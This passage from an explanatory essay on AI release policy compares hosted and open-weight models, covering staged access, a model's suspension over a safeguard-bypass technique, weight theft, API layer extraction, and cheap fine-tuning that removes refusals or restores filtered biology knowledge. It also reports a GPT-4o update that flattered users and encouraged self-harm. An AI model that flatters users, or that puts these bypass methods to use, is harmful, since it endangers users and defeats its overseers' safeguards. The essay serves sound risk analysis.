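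The framework also sets a stricter limit on dangerous abilities for published models than for hosted ones, because more people can misuse a published model and the developer can't stop them. Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can publish a green model, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should not release a red one without reassessing it. They also advise developers to review the combined effect of successive releases.

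Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in 2026. Security partners tested it in controlled settings, then the company widened access and offered an API, and it published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. OpenAI had staged GPT-2 by publishing increasingly large models, each of which stayed permanently in circulation. Because Z.AI instead staged access to a single model, it could have stopped at any point before publishing the weights and left none in public hands, as long as no partner leaked a copy.

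The framework still has some of the earlier guidance's weaknesses. It is voluntary, and one of its two authors is a company that would have to apply it to its own products. It relies on an overall judgement of risk instead of a fixed test, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. Its options for yellow models include letting approved users download the weights, which is how Meta lost control of LLaMA.

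If a developer discovers after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, Tse and colleagues say the companies that host or build on it have to respond, for instance by checking who their users are and monitoring what they do. They do not propose a recall. They accept that this approach has limits too, because people who upload altered versions do not reliably keep the original restrictions on use. Users who run the model on their own computers do not need a host.

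## Hosted access and lasting safeguards as ways to keep caution reversible

OpenAI and Meta widened access to GPT-2 and LLaMA mainly by giving out more copies, which neither could take back. A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can widen access without giving out copies. It can open the model to a few testers, then to selected customers, then to everyone, and only then decide whether to publish the weights. Until it publishes them, it can still monitor use and shut the model down, which it could not do with downloaded copies.

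This order also helps with the problem that a developer may learn what the public will do with a model only by releasing it. A host can watch real users while it can still reverse its decision. Waiting also loses less, because most of the people who would benefit from the model can already use it. In the earlier illustration, waiting gained 1 when the chance of being overtaken was 0.4. If hosting the model in the meantime halved the loss from waiting to 1 and raised the chance of detecting a harmful model from 50% to 60%, the gain would be 2.6.

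Hosted use is an imperfect guide to what people would do with the weights, because someone planning a crime may avoid a service that keeps records, and most hosted users cannot alter the model. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) discuss a closer test, in which customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers. They expect that a developer using this as a step towards releasing the weights would leave the training data unrestricted, to see more realistic misuse. The developer would have to tolerate some misuse during the trial but could end the trial.

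### From GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI hosted GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, and never published its weights. In June 2020 it offered the model through an API to people it chose from a waiting list, and in November 2021 it dropped the waiting list in the countries it served. Keeping the weights private let OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 models in January 2024, which it could not have done with GPT-2 because those weights were already public.

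Other developers still caught up with GPT-3. The public got a model of similar quality when LLaMA leaked, 33 months after the API opened. The equivalent wait for GPT-2 was six months. Much of the difference is probably due to the cost of training, since the Brown students' budget would not have paid for a model of GPT-3's size. Hosting also helped, because the people on the waiting list never received a file they could leak.

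By 2026 developers were also varying what each group of users could do. On 3 September OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced requests about cybersecurity, and OpenAI reserves the full abilities for a small group of testers. In June Anthropic had released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, which has strong safeguards for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer and went only to trusted partners working on computer defence. If Anthropic had published the weights, any user could have removed Fable 5's extra safeguards.

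### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later in response to a US government order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

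Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a technique that researchers at Amazon had found for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that less capable models could do the same, and that the technique exposed none of Mythos 5's special abilities. It then trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, a little over 18 days after the suspension.

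Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in describing the flaw as minor. But the withdrawal itself is not in doubt, and it stopped all use of a model that Anthropic said was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A similar order to Meta in March 2023 could have stopped new downloads from Meta's servers, but anyone who had the torrent could have kept using LLaMA.

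The case also suggests that a developer keeps learning after release. Outside testers and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch, yet by the third day the government had a report of a new technique. A host can act on such a report by changing the filter, as Anthropic did.

The suspension was a crude remedy, though, because customers who had done nothing wrong lost the model without notice, including some who were using it to defend computer systems. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, calls the order an escalation in the American use of export controls. Anyone who can give orders to the host can withdraw the model, and may do so for poor reasons. People who prefer open weights because they fear concentrated power can fairly cite this case, since no one else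 could have switched off a copy on their own computer.

### What a host cannot take back

Suspending a model stops new answers, but users keep the ones they already have. Anyone who used Fable 5 to find a software flaw on 11 June still knew about the flaw on 13 June. In April 2025, as Casper and colleagues recount, OpenAI reversed an update to its hosted GPT-4o model after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The reversal protected later users but could not undo earlier conversations. Withdrawing a model therefore reduces the harm, and withdrawing it sooner reduces the harm more.

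Rivals can also train their own models on a hosted model's answers, which is called distillation. Stanford's Alpaca team did this with 52,000 examples from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. OpenAI shut that model down in January 2024, but the examples are still public. A host can limit how fast each customer sends requests and look for accounts that seem to be collecting training data, but 52,000 requests are easy to spread over many accounts. Hosting a model therefore makes a leak less likely than giving out copies does, but it makes imitation easier than keeping the model private would.

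### Theft of the weights

A developer can withdraw a hosted model only as long as nobody else has the weights. An employee might copy them, or a criminal group or foreign intelligence service might break in. In a 2024 report on securing model weights, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, identified 38 distinct ways to attack them. The thief might post the weights online, as LLaMA's leaker did, or keep them secret. If the theft stays secret, fewer people get the model, but they may be unusually capable, and the developer may not know that it has lost control.

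Also in 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer from each of two small OpenAI models without a break-in, by sending requests through the API for under $20. One layer is useless alone, so this was a long way from stealing a model. The attack matters more for split deployment, a compromise in which users run part of a model themselves and the developer keeps the rest on its servers. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small. Researchers do not yet know how much harder this becomes as the model or the hidden part grows.

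Another compromise is to give users an encrypted model that works only on requests the developer has encrypted for it. Existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, fewer than the smallest GPT-2 had. Neither compromise is practical yet for a leading model.

There is little public evidence on how well companies protect their weights, because companies have good reasons to keep their defences secret and a successful thief has no reason to disclose the theft. The risk also accumulates. If, to take a hypothetical figure, a model's weights have a 2% chance of being stolen each year, the chance over five years is nearly 10%. A company that runs the same model on several cloud platforms has more places to defend. It can reduce the risk by limiting how many staff can copy the weights, and end it by deleting them when it retires the model, if they haven't already been stolen.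 These measures make a leak less likely but don't help determine whether the model is dangerous.

### Testing the worst version of gpt-oss

A developer that intends to publish weights needs other measures, which either take effect before publication or are built into the released file, and none of them can recall a copy that someone has already downloaded.

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, its researchers tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as a capable attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this work, which assumed an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. The researchers fine-tuned one version to stop refusing harmful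 requests, and others to be as capable as possible in biology and in breaking into computer systems. They kept all these versions private.

They compared the results with those from three leading open-weight models and from o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below its High danger level. In biology, a model reaches High if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

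The refusals almost disappeared, with no loss of general ability. The version trained for biology was about level with o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, scoring one point higher. It scored below o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests and was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than a model from DeepSeek.

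Training gpt-oss for cyberattacks made little difference. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve three-quarters of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on somebody else's network probably could not.

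According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach High in either field. The results contributed to the decision to release the models.

This was a better test than any OpenAI had run on GPT-2. The company now had a defined level of danger to compare the results with, and it tested modified versions that others might make as well as the model it planned to publish. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

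The tests raise the chance of discovering a danger in time, but they have limits. Wallace and colleagues had fairly little specialist training data and used simple supporting software. They also did not try adding back the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Attackers in 2027 will have methods that nobody had in 2025, so the true worst case may be worse than the estimate. OpenAI also ran most of the tests itself, and it wanted to publish the model.

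### Leaving dangerous material out

Most safeguards can be bypassed or removed once a model's weights are published. A filter that checks a model's answers is a separate program, and users can choose not to run it. Training a model to refuse changes the weights, but other people can reverse this cheaply. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of the largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200 of computing. Developers have tried to make such training harder to reverse, but Casper and colleagues report that when other teams attacked the results, the best methods lasted only several hundred steps of fine-tuning (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights).

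A model might resist tampering longer if it had never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, about the size of the smallest LLaMA. One learned from the full collection of text. For the others, a program first removed documents containing several terms linked to biological threats. In one version, a second program checked some of the flagged documents and restored those that seemed harmless. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of all documents, and filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

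The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on the biology that O'Brien and colleagues used as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, but equally well on other subjects. Their resistance to fine-tuning was the strongest result of 2025 for a safeguard built into published weights. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods.

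Filtering training data leaves a serious gap. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a document containing the removed information, the model could use it to answer questions. A user can supply such documents by connecting the model to a search engine. An added form of safety training helped at first, but no defence O'Brien's team tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. A model without the information may still be less useful for research than one trained on it, as a layman searches the medical literature less well than a doctor. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this on large models.

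Filtering training data has also worked unevenly. OpenAI roughly halved some biology material in gpt-oss's training data, and Wallace and colleagues saw no clear effect on the model's biology scores. This is weak evidence against filtering, since about half the material remained. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing a whole field of science seems to work better than removing a niche topic or trying to prevent a general habit such as abusive language. Filtering is especially awkward for computer security, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

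### The price of putting it back

Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is a lower barrier than it may sound. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such attack on the *Deep Ignorance* model takes about ten hours on a single modern processor and costs about $50. The attacker needs only about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. The estimate assumes that the attacker knows how to fine-tune a model and already has suitable text, which some people may find harder to get.

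Maiwald and colleagues also tested filtering on models that predict the sequence of building blocks in a protein, as language models predict words. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters without any viral proteins. The filtered models did worse on tasks involving viruses, with larger losses in larger models, but their performance on other tasks barely changed. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost ability and cost at most about $80 for the largest model. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) had warned that attackers might recover abilities that developers of biology models had tried to exclude.

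Recovery cost more in larger models. If the cost rose in proportion to size, recovery in a model a hundred times larger than the largest one tested would cost about $8,000. This is a long extrapolation, but a small criminal group could still afford that amount.

A newer method makes a removed ability even harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical text from the training data and repeatedly interrupted training to make the model worse at predicting such text. With a 1-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to restore the ability as after filtering alone. If the cost rose by the same factor, a $50 attack would cost $1,000, but nobody knows whether that factor would hold for a larger model or another subject. Earlier defences have often looked weaker once other teams attacked them.

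Only one person has to pay to restore a missing ability, because that person can also post the result for everyone else. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Filtering may therefore delay the harm, and it protects against people who would only use the original file, but later attackers can use a posted version without spending $50 or $1,000 themselves.

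Some researchers are working on a way to combine filtering with hosting. They train a model so that dangerous knowledge collects in a small part of the weights, which the developer can remove. The developer could host the full model for vetted users and publish the reduced one. Thieves could still take the full model, and outsiders could still retrain the published one.

A lasting safeguard would change the decision about whether to publish. In the earlier example, the harm was 100, the chance of being overtaken was 0.4, and waiting was worth 1 more than publishing at once. If filtering halved the harm to 50, waiting would be worth 0.5 less than publishing at once, so the developer should publish. But if the developer published because it trusted the filtering, and a $50 attack then defeated it, the developer would have released a model that it should have held back.
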